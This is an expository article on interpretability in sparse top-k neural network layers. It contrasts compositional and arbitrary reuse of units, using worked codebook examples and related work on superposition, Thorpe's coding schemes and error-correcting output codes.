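# Compositional and arbitrary reuse of units in sparse neural network layers

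## Units, sparse layers and what it means to read a unit

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each number in a layer belongs to a unit, and a unit is active when its number is not zero. In an ordinary layer many units are active for every input, while in a sparse layer only a small share are. Because a sparse layer has few active units at a time and must handle a great many inputs, most of its units are active for many different inputs. Engineers use sparse layers to save computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, hope to look at a single unit in a sparse layer and say what it stands for. Whether this can work depends on why the same unit becomes active for different inputs.

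### A hidden layer and the top-k rule

A hidden layer lies between a network's input and output and consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own learned weights and adds up the products. The sum usually passes through a simple function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation, one number per unit per input. In a language model, the layer repeats this computation at every token (a word or piece of a word), so "one input" means one position in a text together with the text before it.

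The top-k rule adds a competition: the k largest values in the layer survive and the rest become zero. The idea is old. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) traces "k-winner-takes-all" mechanisms back to work of 1988 and notes that most research on them since has aimed at efficiency. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, define the rule unit by unit. Write a₁, …, aₙ for the values that enter it and τₖ(a) for the k-th largest of them. The activation yᵢ of unit i is then

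yᵢ = f(aᵢ) if aᵢ ≥ τₖ(a), and yᵢ = 0 otherwise,

where f is a function such as ReLU.

In a top-k layer, a unit's activation depends on the other units' sums as well as its own, whereas in a plain ReLU layer it depends only on its own. For example, with six units and k = 2, an input might produce the sums 0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 1.7, 0.9 and 1.2. The threshold is the second largest sum, 1.7, so the activations are 0, 2.1, 0, 1.7, 0 and 0. Unit 6 is inactive even though its sum is positive. If another input produces the sums 0.3, 0.8, −0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, the threshold falls to 0.9 and the activations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.2. Unit 6 is now active, although its sum has not changed.

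Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, used the rule in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input through a hidden layer. They left out ReLU, so picking the k winners was the only non-linear step. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adopted the rule for autoencoders that analyse other networks, partly because k sets the number of active units directly, whereas the usual penalty on activations needs tuning and also shrinks the activations that survive. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put the rule inside the language model itself. The hidden layers of their small model compute V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)), where x is the layer's input, V_in holds the weights that produce the sums, and V_out holds one output vector per unit. The layer adds up the output vectors of the surviving units, each scaled by that unit's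 activation. In their main model, each such layer has 8,192 units, with 8 active at a time.

### The sharing count

Suppose a layer of n units represents M items, where an item is one whole thing such as "red car", and each item activates k units. A table with a row for each item and a column for each unit, marked wherever the item activates the unit, has Mk marks in n columns, so the average unit is activated by Mk/n items.

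With six units and k = 2, fifteen items give 15 × 2 / 6 = 5 items per unit. Items can avoid sharing units only while M is no larger than n/k. Six units can give three items a separate pair each, but a fourth item must reuse units already assigned. Real layers represent far more items than this limit allows. Korznikov and colleagues trained their model on about 4.9 billion tokens with 8 of 8,192 units active at a time, so the average unit was active at roughly 4.8 million positions. Many of those positions repeat the same words, so the number of distinct items is smaller, but it is still far larger than n/k = 1,024.

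The count is only an average, and training can spread the load very unevenly. Makhzani and Frey found that when k was small from the start, a few units came to respond to groups of training examples early on and kept being selected, while the others were never selected and so never learned. These "dead" units leave the rest with more to represent. To prevent this, Makhzani and Frey lowered k over the first half of training, for example from 100 to 15. Korznikov and colleagues reset units that had almost stopped firing, but 3.5% were still dead in the model they chose.

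Nor does the count give any information about which items end up sharing a unit.

### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red" or "red car". The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Any function of the input" includes mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "Any property that people understand" excludes properties that a network has discovered but nobody has yet recognised, such as a chemical structure. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, but acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

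A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Responding to many inputs does not by itself make a unit polysemantic, since a unit that detects a certain curve is active for every picture containing that curve but still has one meaning. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a standard example of a polysemantic unit, found in a vision network, that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They grant that a cat's paw and the front of a car might share some deep property, but think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

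The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that, by the pigeonhole principle, a network with more features than units can't give each feature its own unit. They give the example of storing three colours in two units, with red as the pair of activations (1, 0), green as (−½, √3/2) and blue as (−½, −√3/2), evenly spaced around a circle. Different mixtures can then produce the same activations. One third of red alone gives (⅓, 0), and so does full red with two thirds each of green and blue, which is salmon. If at most two of the colours can be present at once, each pair of activations corresponds to only one mixture. Sparse features can share units with little confusion because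 they seldom occur together. Researchers observe polysemanticity in units, while superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, and one can occur without the other.

### What reading a unit would give

Unit-level interpretability means being able to say briefly what a single unit stands for, regardless of what the other units are doing. Elhage and colleagues compare a network's weights to a program's code and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only if you know what its variables hold. Being able to interpret each unit independently is the most important part of the definition, because there are too many combinations of units to describe. A layer with 8,192 units, 8 of them active, has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible sets of active units. An automated procedure could feasibly label the 8,192 units one by one.

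In practice, the first use of reading a unit is to label it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write short explanations for the units of the much smaller GPT-2, such as "activates for military related words". Korznikov and colleagues used a common test of such labels. A language model describes a unit from the contexts that activate it most strongly, then gets twenty new passages, ten of which activate the unit, and has to sort them using only the description. A label that fits a unit's fifty strongest examples may still fit the unit poorly overall. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared ordinary units with the features of transcoders, which are sparse substitutes trained to imitate a layer. The ordinary units were about as easy to recognise as the transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably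 harder to recognise across the full range of activation.

Labels are more useful when the labelled units form a circuit, a group of units that together produce some behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studies agreement between subject and verb in phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Units active at the subject mostly encode whether the noun is singular or plural, and units in very late layers, active just before the verb, encode whether the coming verb is singular or plural. Korznikov and colleagues traced the circuit for the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which their model continues with "eat". When they set all but eleven units to zero, "eat" kept 95% of its original probability. Some of the eleven respond to single words of the prompt, one responds to the character's hunger, and others promote verbs.

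Changing one unit on purpose is the strictest of these uses, because it tests whether the label fits what the unit causes as well as what activates it. Bricken and colleagues count a component as understood only when the two agree. When Korznikov and colleagues forced the hunger unit to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and verbs like "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. Takahashi and colleagues added a constant to single units in a top-k language model while it continued "Once upon a time". Raising a unit they had labelled "work" produced a passage about a power plant and an engine, which fits the label loosely. Raising one labelled "number" had a clear effect, producing little besides number words.

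### The hope and the doubt

Researchers hope that competition in top-k hidden layers will make each unit represent one thing. Elhage and colleagues gave an early version of this argument for a softer kind of competition, in which large activations suppress small ones without removing them. Their function leaves the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Because this weakens features spread over several units, training should favor putting each feature on one unit. In blinded tests, the share of units for which a person could quickly find a clear meaning rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. However, a later step in the same layer rescaled the activations, which seems to have let spread-out features survive in small values that were even harder to interpret.

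Top-k closes that particular route, since a zero stays zero under any such rescaling. Korznikov and colleagues express the hope strongly, writing that in a wide layer with a small k, "each neuron must specialise". *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) gives some mathematical support, proving that under certain conditions every unit of a competitive layer ends up encoding exactly one category, such as a particular colour or position. The conditions are demanding. The network must solve a large enough variety of tasks perfectly, and the units must compete in separate groups, with one winner per group and with groups that match the number and size of the underlying variables. The proof does not cover top-k layers, which have no such groups and whose k winners may come from anywhere in the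 layer.

Top-k fixes how many units are active, but not what a set of active units means. Six units with k = 2 can form fifteen different pairs, so a layer could assign a different pair to each of fifteen unrelated items. Each unit would then belong to five pairs, and someone who knew only that unit 2 was active could not tell which of five items was present. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) argues more generally that the search for meaning becomes exponentially harder if any joint collection of units may carry a feature.

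Trained networks sometimes compute with such combinations. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studied small networks that had learned logical formulas. The paper illustrates the scheme with a layer that has to detect when inputs 3 and 6 are both on. Both inputs feed units 4 and 10, and each unit computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are on. Other pairs of inputs have their own sets of units, which may overlap slightly. A unit that belongs to more than one set is polysemantic. According to the paper, the choice of units has little to do with the function they compute and serves to bring the right inputs together. These networks were tiny and did not use top-k, so they show that training can find such codes, but not that a top-k layer will learn them.

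Bricken and colleagues raised a different objection, which does concern extreme sparsity. They trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic units. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose four features A, B, C and D are equally common and never occur together, each calls for a different next word, and the model has a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model does better when the unit has two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that sparse architecture alone would not produce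 language models with readable units, but newer top-k models have reopened the question.

Both sides accept that units serve many inputs, because the count Mk/n requires it. They disagree about whether the inputs that share a unit are related. In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) observed that one familiar term had been used for two different arrangements, and the same distinction applies to sparse layers. Inputs can share a unit because they share a property, or merely because the unit is one bit in a code that was assigned without regard to their content.

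## Two reasons one unit can serve many inputs

A small layer can illustrate both reasons. It has 16 units, 2 of which are active for any input. It represents 64 items, which are all the combinations of eight colours (red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, black, white) and eight objects (car, house, cup, hat, chair, boat, ball, key). Each item has two components, which are properties that several items share and that can recombine with others. For example, "red" is a component of "red car" and seven other items. An item's code word is the set of units that are active for it, and the codebook is a table of every item and its code word.

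### One set of patterns, two codebooks

In the compositional code, units 1 to 8 stand for the colours and units 9 to 16 for the objects, in the order above. "Red car" has the code word {1, 9} and "red house" has {1, 10}. In the shuffled code, the same 64 code words are randomly assigned to the items, one per item. The table compares the two codes for six items, using one possible random assignment.

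| Item | Compositional code | Shuffled code |
|---|---|---|
| red car | 1, 9 | 4, 14 |
| red house | 1, 10 | 7, 9 |
| red cup | 1, 11 | 2, 16 |
| blue car | 5, 9 | 1, 12 |
| blue house | 5, 10 | 4, 11 |
| green boat | 4, 14 | 1, 9 |

Under this deal, "red car" and "red house" have no unit in common, while "red car" and "blue house" share unit 4.

The usual counts are the same for both codes. Each item activates two of the 16 units, or 12.5%. Each unit serves 64 × 2 / 16 = 8 items, because its number appears on eight cards. Each item shares a unit with 14 others, because seven other cards have the same first number, seven have the same second number, and none has both. The remaining 49 items share no unit with it.

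The shuffle also keeps the division of the units into two groups. Sixteen units can form 120 pairs, but both codes use only the 64 pairs that take one unit from each half of the layer, so units 1 and 2 are never active together in either code. If all items are equally common and arrive in random order, someone who saw only the activations could not tell the codes apart by any statistic. Unequal frequencies would give a hint, because if most inputs were red, unit 1 would be active unusually often in the compositional code, whereas the shuffle would probably have spread the red items over several units.

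The two codes are also ambiguous equally often when a layer represents two items at once, with four active units. In the compositional code, "red car" with "blue house" activates units 1, 5, 9 and 10, and so does "red house" with "blue car". *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes this as the binding problem, since the active units don't show which properties belong together. In the shuffled code, the pairs that activate the same units are unrelated. With the assignment in the table, "red house" with "blue car" activates the same units as "green boat" with whichever item was assigned {7, 12}.

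The two codes differ in which items share units. "Red car" has a component in common with 14 other items: the seven other red things and the seven other cars. In the compositional code, it shares a unit with exactly these 14. In the shuffled code, it shares a unit with 14 items drawn at random from the other 63, so on average only 14 × 14 / 63, or about three, of them also share a component with it. The chance that a shuffle restores a compositional code is negligible. Of the 64!, or about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹, ways to assign the 64 pairs of units to the 64 items, only 2 × 8! × 8!, or about 3.3 billion, give every colour its own unit in one half of the layer and every object its own unit in the other.

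### The two definitions

Let S(u) be the set of items for which unit u is active. Reuse of u is compositional if S(u) is exactly the set of items that have some component c. In the compositional code, S(1) is the set of eight red things. Reuse of u is arbitrary if no component accounts for S(u), and each item in the set activates u only because its assigned code word happens to include u. In the shuffled code, S(1) contains "blue car", "green boat" and six other items whose code words also happen to include unit 1.

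A whole codebook can also be compositional or arbitrary. In the compositional code, an item's code word is the union of its components' code words, so {1} for "red" and {9} for "car" give {1, 9} for "red car". Sixteen entries therefore determine all 64 code words. The shuffled code has no such rule, so you have to look up the units for "red car" in the full table.

"Arbitrary" here describes only how a code word relates to the content of its item. There can still be a reason that the code word came about. In the small logical networks of Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, for example, the sets of units that training produced were useful.

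The definitions describe two pure cases, and a trained unit could fall anywhere between them. Suppose only "red car" and "blue house" swap code words in the compositional code. Unit 1 is then active for seven things because they are red, and for a blue house because of the codebook.

Units work the same way in both codes. Each unit stands for a set of items, and an item is the intersection of the sets of its active units, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart describe for distributed representations. In the compositional code, the set of red things and the set of cars have only the red car in common. In the shuffled code, S(4) and S(14) are mixed sets of eight items each, and they also have only the red car in common.

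They add that the sets should be chosen so that membership in one implies something about membership in others, because a connection between units can then express the implication. This criterion separates the two codes only when sets outside the 64-item layer are considered. Within the layer, activity in unit 1 rules out units 2 to 8 in both codes and gives no information about units 9 to 16. But if another layer has a unit for things that are easy to see at night, a connection to it from a "white" unit can be useful for all eight white items. A unit whose eight items came from a shuffle would rarely support such a connection.

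### Thorpe's four codes

The distinction has a history in neuroscience, where people long discussed it under other names. In 1989 Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes and units that are either on or off to illustrate four codes, which he called local, semi-local, semi-distributed and highly distributed. Olah borrowed these examples for the 2023 note. Applied to the 64 items, they look like this (the numbers of units are for this example and are not Thorpe's):

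| Thorpe's code | Units | Active per item | What one unit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 64 | 1 | one item, such as "red car" |
| Semi-local | 16 | 2 | one component, such as "red" |
| Semi-distributed | 10 | 4 | a share in the code words of several colours or several objects |
| Highly distributed | 6 | 3 on average | one bit of a six-bit number |

Going down the table, the number of units falls and the share of active units rises from under 2% to a half. The traditional reading therefore puts the four codes on one scale, from local to distributed. Olah reads them as combinations of two separate strategies, composition and superposition. The semi-local code uses only composition, with one unit for each of its sixteen features (eight colours and eight objects). The highly distributed code uses only superposition, packing 64 features into six units. Its features are whole items,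 as in the local code, rather than colours and objects. Olah points out that this change of features is easy to miss when looking only at how many units are active.

The single scale doesn't separate the shuffled code from the semi-local code, because both have 16 units with 2 active. In Olah's terms, though, the shuffled code belongs with the highly distributed code, since its features are 64 whole items that share 16 units. Among Thorpe's codes, shuffling removes structure only from one that uses components. Dealing the code words of the local code at random gives another local code with the units in a different order, and shuffling the highly distributed code just renumbers the items.

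A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to detect some property. A successful probe is not enough to show compositional reuse. In the local code, a probe could detect "red" by adding up the eight units for red things. Olah still doesn't think this code has a "red" feature, since nothing in it represents redness separately from the individual red items. In the highly distributed code, a probe fails for most colours and shapes.

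Olah wrote in the note that neuroscientists or connectionists had quite possibly made the same distinction before, and asked readers for references. One precursor is *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* (Spratling and Johnson, 2004), which argued that neither of the two usual tests can separate local from distributed codes.

One of these tests is to examine what a unit responds to. Spratling and Johnson compare a bit of ASCII, the standard code that stores each letter or digit as a string of bits, with a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to a person's grandmother. Both are selective, since the bit is on only for certain characters and the cell only for views of one woman. They are right that selectivity alone doesn't distinguish the two, but the views all have the grandmother in common, while the characters generally have no such shared feature. ASCII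 isn't purely arbitrary, though, because one of its bits distinguishes lower-case from upper-case letters.

The other test is to count the active units. Spratling and Johnson imagine a network with one unit per letter, which has one active unit for the input "a" and two for "ab", although the code is the same. They therefore object to k-winners-take-all rules, which force the same number of units to be active whatever the input contains. In the 64-item layer, a plain patch of red needs only unit 1, but the rule with k = 2 still selects a second unit. Many top-k layers reduce this problem by also applying ReLU, which can leave fewer than k units active.

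Spratling and Johnson concluded that "local" and "distributed" describe how one mechanism responds to different inputs. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary from the same period, likewise called the two terms a poor description of coding strategies. Spratling and Johnson did not divide distributed codes into two kinds, but they mention "featural codes", in which each unit stands for a meaningful part of the input. These correspond to the compositional code.

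### Components that share units

Thorpe's semi-distributed code uses both strategies at once. Suppose five units represent the eight colours, with a pair of units for each colour, and five others represent the eight objects in the same way. Five units can form ten pairs, which is more than enough. One arbitrary choice of pairs for the colours is:

| Colour | Units | Colour | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
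| red | 1, 2 | blue | 2, 4 |
| orange | 3, 4 | purple | 3, 5 |
| yellow | 1, 5 | black | 2, 3 |
| green | 1, 3 | white | 4, 5 |

"Red" is a true component in this code. Units 1 and 2 are active together for all eight red items and for no others, so the pair means "red", as unit 1 alone did in the compositional code. But unit 1 is now active for all 24 red, yellow and green items, and these colours share it only because of how pairs of units were assigned to colours. Reuse is therefore compositional for the feature "red" but arbitrary for the unit, and to say that a layer reuses its parts compositionally, one has to specify whether the parts are features or units. Olah makes the same point about Thorpe's example, in which units A and B together mean green and units D and E together mean square. The units are polysemantic, and it is more natural to treat the combinations as the features.

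Like other codes in superposition, this one relies on features seldom occurring together. If an item could have two colours, red with orange would activate the same units (1, 2, 3 and 4) as green with blue. Olah calls the combinations that never occur "holes" in the space of possible patterns, which the network can use to store more features. This reduces the competition Olah sees between composition and superposition for a layer's limited capacity.

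Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, take up Olah's reading of Thorpe and describe a further mixed case. They start from a problem with adding things up. If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for "duck" to a vector for "capybara", a duck on a capybara looks the same as a capybara on a duck. The network can avoid this by transforming each vector according to its role before adding. With x for the animal on top and y for the animal below, the representation is

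r = Ax + By,

where A and B are two different matrices. If A and B are random rotations and there are enough dimensions, the transformed vectors barely interfere, and a later layer can recover both animals and their positions.

"Duck" is still a component, because the same vector for "duck" enters every scene with a duck. But it has two code words, one for the top position and one for the bottom. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features". They place the scheme between Thorpe's semi-distributed and highly distributed codes, since it combines two dense codes by superposition. A researcher who found the two code words separately might take them for unrelated features and wrongly conclude that a unit active in both has two meanings. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a possibility to look for and leave open how far real networks work this way.

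### Components that lie between units

A unit can also respond to several components in a code without superposition. For example, the simplest way for two units to represent the components "red" and "car" is with red as (1, 0), car as (0, 1) and red car as (1, 1). Rotating these vectors by 45 degrees changes red to (0.71, 0.71), car to (−0.71, 0.71) and red car to (0, 1.41). Both units now respond to both components, and unit 1 is at zero for a red car even though it responds to red and to car separately.

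A later layer can still recover the value that unit 1 had before the rotation. If it multiplies both activations by 0.71 and adds the products, it gets 1 for red, 0 for car and 1 for red car. Each component still has its own direction, but the directions no longer line up with the units. Olah calls this a trivial sense in which a code can be distributed, and sets it aside because the geometry is the same and because it cannot occur in units that are only on or off.

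There is a more practical reason to set it aside for top-k layers. Elhage and colleagues explain that in some parts of a network, the units are no more special than any other directions, so it makes little sense to ask what single units mean. For example, one can apply any invertible transformation to a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word, and undo it in the weights that follow without changing the model's behaviour. An activation function generally prevents this because it acts on each unit separately. They call the result a privileged basis, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with units, though they stress that this is not guaranteed.

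The top-k rule creates an especially strong privileged basis. If you rotate the 16-unit compositional code at random, practically every unit takes a non-zero value for every item. A rule that keeps only the two largest values discards the other fourteen, so the layer cannot hold the rotated code intact. Rotation alone is therefore an unlikely explanation when a unit in a top-k layer responds to several unrelated components.

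### Arbitrary codes by design

Engineers have built arbitrary codes on purpose. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri (1995) sought to improve programs that sort inputs into many classes, such as the ten digits, by giving each class a code word of ones and zeros and training a separate yes-or-no function for each bit. To classify a new input, the program evaluates all the functions and picks the class whose code word differs from the result in the fewest bits. The number of differing bits is called the Hamming distance.

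"Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes" sets out two codes for the digits that closely match the two kinds of reuse. The first has six bits with meanings such as "contains a vertical line" and "contains a closed curve". The bit for a vertical line is on for 1, 4 and 5 because all three contain one, at least in the style of handwriting assumed for the code. The second has 15 bits, which split the digits without regard to their shapes. One of these bits is on for 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9. Another is on for the even digits, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Nobody designed that bit to detect evenness, and evenness isn't visible in the shape of a digit, so a bit can fit a simple label by coincidence.

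Because the bits of the 15-bit code don't need to mean anything, its code words can all differ from each other in at least seven bits. The program therefore still picks the right digit if three of the functions make a mistake. In the meaningful code, 4 and 5 differ only in the bit for a curve open to the left, so a mistake in that bit confuses them. In the 64-item example, items that share a unit differ in two positions and all others differ in four, whether the code is compositional or shuffled. A difference of two positions is too small to correct even one error. Arbitrary code words correct errors only if a person or a training process has also spaced them far apart.

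On a task of pronouncing English text, decision trees with an error-correcting code got 74.3% of letters right, against 66.7% with an older code whose bits had meanings. With neural networks the gap was smaller, at 74.9% against 71.5%. The codes also differed in how far apart their codewords were, so these results don't show that bits without meanings are better in themselves. The error-correcting code needed larger trees. For the sounds of letters, the tree for each bit averaged 901 leaves, compared with 61 when each tree recognised a single class. Dietterich and Bakiri advised against the method where people need to understand the trees.

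They also shuffled their codebook, as the shuffled code does with the 64 items. They randomly assigned the code words to the classes five times, and accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 73.8%. They concluded that the assignment did not matter, although they had acknowledged that some assignments might be much better than others.

Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, tested that possibility exhaustively. With ten classes, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign a codebook's code words to the classes. Training a system for each would have taken far too long, so they trained one classifier for each of the 512 ways to split ten classes into two groups and assembled every assignment from those. On handwritten digits, with the same random eight-bit codebook throughout, accuracy ranged from about 77% for the worst assignment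 to about 88.5% for the best.

Assignments did best when they gave similar code words to similar classes. Evron and colleagues measured how similar classes were by how often simple classifiers confused them. On a set of small photographs, accuracy averaged about 32.5% when similar classes had similar code words and about 25.5% when dissimilar classes did. Similar code words help because each bit requires a classifier to separate two groups of classes. If the digits 4 and 9 look alike and fall in the same group, the classifier doesn't have to tell them apart. Assignment made much less difference in a codebook whose code words are all equally far apart, since no two classes can then have more similar code words than any other two.

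This also explains why Dietterich and Bakiri got similar results from five random assignments of codewords to classes. Random assignments are nearly always middling, and Dietterich and Bakiri never tested one that gave similar classes similar codewords. Evron and colleagues note that the assignment matters most when the classifiers are weak, so using decision trees may also have reduced the effect.

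The best assignments in that experiment still fall short of a compositional code. They place similar classes close together, but a bit that is on for 4, 7 and 9 may group them by general resemblance rather than by a part that all three contain. In all of this work, people also chose the code words and trained each bit to match them, with many bits on at any time. A hidden layer under a top-k rule has no preset code words and has to develop its own through training.

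## When a sparse layer gains from each kind of reuse

Training favours whichever code words lower a network's error. Arbitrary reuse makes more code words available and can make similar items easier to tell apart. Compositional reuse lets a network handle combinations absent from its training data. Which helps more depends on the items, the task and the size of k.

### Counting code words

In the 64-item layer, every code word takes one unit from each half of the layer. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020) call this arrangement a sparse block code in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*. In such a code, the n units form k blocks of n/k units and exactly one unit in each block is active, which gives (n/k)ᵏ code words. Under a plain top-k rule, any k units can be active, which gives C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) code words.

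With 16 units and k = 2, blocks allow 8² = 64 code words and free choice allows 120. With 8,192 units and k = 8, the size of the layers in Korznikov and colleagues' model, blocks allow 1,024⁸ = 2⁸⁰ code words, or 80 bits. Free choice allows about 5 × 10²⁶, or 89 bits, which is roughly 400 times as many code words but only 11% more bits. However wide the layer is, free choice allows at most kᵏ/k! times as many code words as blocks do, which adds less than 1.45 bits per active unit. Frady and colleagues note that associative memories, which retrieve a stored pattern from an incomplete one, can hold almost as much information with block codes as with unrestricted sparse patterns.

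Blocks suit items that have one value for each of k properties, though blocks alone do not make a code compositional, since the shuffled code has the same two blocks. With eight properties of 1,024 values each, 8,192 units can represent 2⁸⁰ different items and still have one unit per value. Korznikov and colleagues' training data has 4.9 billion tokens, so even if every position were a different item, there would be fewer than 2³³ items. A layer whose items share components therefore has more code words than it needs, and free choice adds little.

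### Components that combine and items that don't

A compositional code can run short of units. Adding a ninth colour to the 64-item layer would require a seventeenth unit, whereas an arbitrary code could represent 56 more unrelated items with the existing 16 units before it used all 120 pairs.

Olah describes a general trade-off in which composition and superposition compete for a layer's activation patterns. A layer of m on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can each be present or absent in any combination, the layer must distinguish 2ⁿ cases, so n can be no larger than m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, and the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ of them, although a later layer then needs a non-linear step to retrieve them. Olah considers this trade-off equivalent to the one Elhage and colleagues described in terms of feature sparsity, because features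 that are rarely present rarely occur together.

The same count works for a top-k layer. Suppose that every input contains exactly s of M features and that any s of them can occur together. There are then C(M, s) kinds of input, and the layer can tell them apart only if C(M, s) is no larger than C(n, k). For 8,192 on-off units with 8 active, this gives the following limits:

| Features present at once (s) | Most features the layer can distinguish (M) |
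|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 |
| 4 | about 10 million |
| 2 | about 30 trillion |
| 1 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

If any eight features can occur together, the layer can have no more features than units, and arbitrary code words have no advantage over one unit per feature. The limit rises steeply when fewer features occur at a time. A real layer would stay far below the larger limits, because later layers have to read out the features, and code words that share nearly all their units would be hard to tell apart. But a moderate number of arbitrary code words causes little confusion. Two code words of eight units chosen at random from 8,192 share an average of 8 × 8 / 8,192 units, so fewer than one pair in a hundred overlaps at all.

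Keeping k fixed also limits how much a wider layer can gain. In compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from a small number of measurements, a layer that uses all its units needs roughly

n ≥ C · s · log(M/s)

units to recover any s of M features, where C is a constant, as Frady and colleagues set out. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with n. Under a top-k rule with k = 8, doubling the width multiplies the number of code words by only about 2⁸ = 256.

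### Combinations that training never showed

Suppose training leaves out eight of the 64 items, including "red boat", but shows every colour and every object in other items. In the compositional code, a red boat still activates units 1 and 14, the units for "red" and "boat". If a later layer has learned from red cars and red cups to produce the word "red" when unit 1 is active, it will do so for the red boat too. In principle, eight well-chosen items are enough to show every colour and every object once.

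In the shuffled code, the other 56 code words don't indicate which units "red boat" should activate. A trained layer would still produce some code word for it, but the later weights on those units would reflect whichever unrelated items had previously activated them.

Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, study this problem with two networks that learn a shared code. One turns an image into a message of discrete symbols, and the other reconstructs the image from the message. One of their data sets has 480,000 combinations of six properties, such as the colour of the floor and the shape of an object. They hold back some combinations for testing, but every value of each property appears in training. They argue that a small sample can suffice only because the images recombine the same properties, and that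 without this structure the sample would carry no information about the other images.

They also draw on a theory of how compositional languages arise. A language that only has to distinguish many meanings can become holistic, with messages assigned arbitrarily, which makes it hard for new speakers to learn. A language that only has to be simple becomes ambiguous. A compositional language can be both expressive and learnable. A hidden layer has no new generations of speakers, so it doesn't face quite the same pressure, but later layers must learn its code from a limited number of examples.

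### Telling similar inputs apart

Sharing components can also get in the way. Suppose a later unit should respond to red cars and blue houses but not to red houses or blue cars. It adds up weighted activations and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold. In the compositional code, with wᵢ for the weight on unit i, the red car and the blue house together contribute

(w₁ + w₉) + (w₅ + w₁₀),

and the red house and the blue car together contribute

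(w₁ + w₁₀) + (w₅ + w₉).

These totals are equal, so no choice of weights can put the first two items above the threshold and the other two below it. In the shuffled code given earlier, "red car" and "blue house" both activate unit 4, while "red house" activates units 7 and 9 and "blue car" activates units 1 and 12. A positive weight on unit 4 alone is therefore enough to separate the two pairs. This overlap is lucky, but code words that don't follow the components generally make such exceptions easier to learn.

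Neuroscientists study a similar trade-off in neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of several kinds of information. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two models of neurons that respond to colour, shape and their combination. Random mixtures make inputs easy to tell apart but generalize poorly, while a simpler, more structured arrangement has the opposite strengths.

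*The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) analyses how sparse a layer should be when its model neurons receive random mixtures of several sources, such as a stimulus and its context. Discrimination means responding differently to similar inputs. Generalization means responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input, which is a narrower requirement than handling a new combination. The best balance depended on the task, but in the realistic cases analysed, it was best for a neuron to respond to about a tenth of the inputs.

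The drawback of very sparse random layers is that they amplify noise. *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* found that projecting inputs through random weights onto a larger layer amplifies their variability, and that the effect grows as that layer becomes sparser. When the threshold is high, most active units are only just above it, so a small disturbance can replace many of them with others.

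The optimal fraction of active units is not always a tenth. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that smooth motor control needs a much denser layer than the one predicted by classical theories, which assume random stimuli. Korznikov and colleagues' layers activate about 0.1% of their units, a hundredth of Barak and colleagues' optimum, but their weights are trained, and training can reduce the effect of noise. A random layer is also less arbitrary than a shuffled codebook, because similar inputs produce similar sums and tend to activate some of the same units.

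### Codes based on content and codes assigned at random

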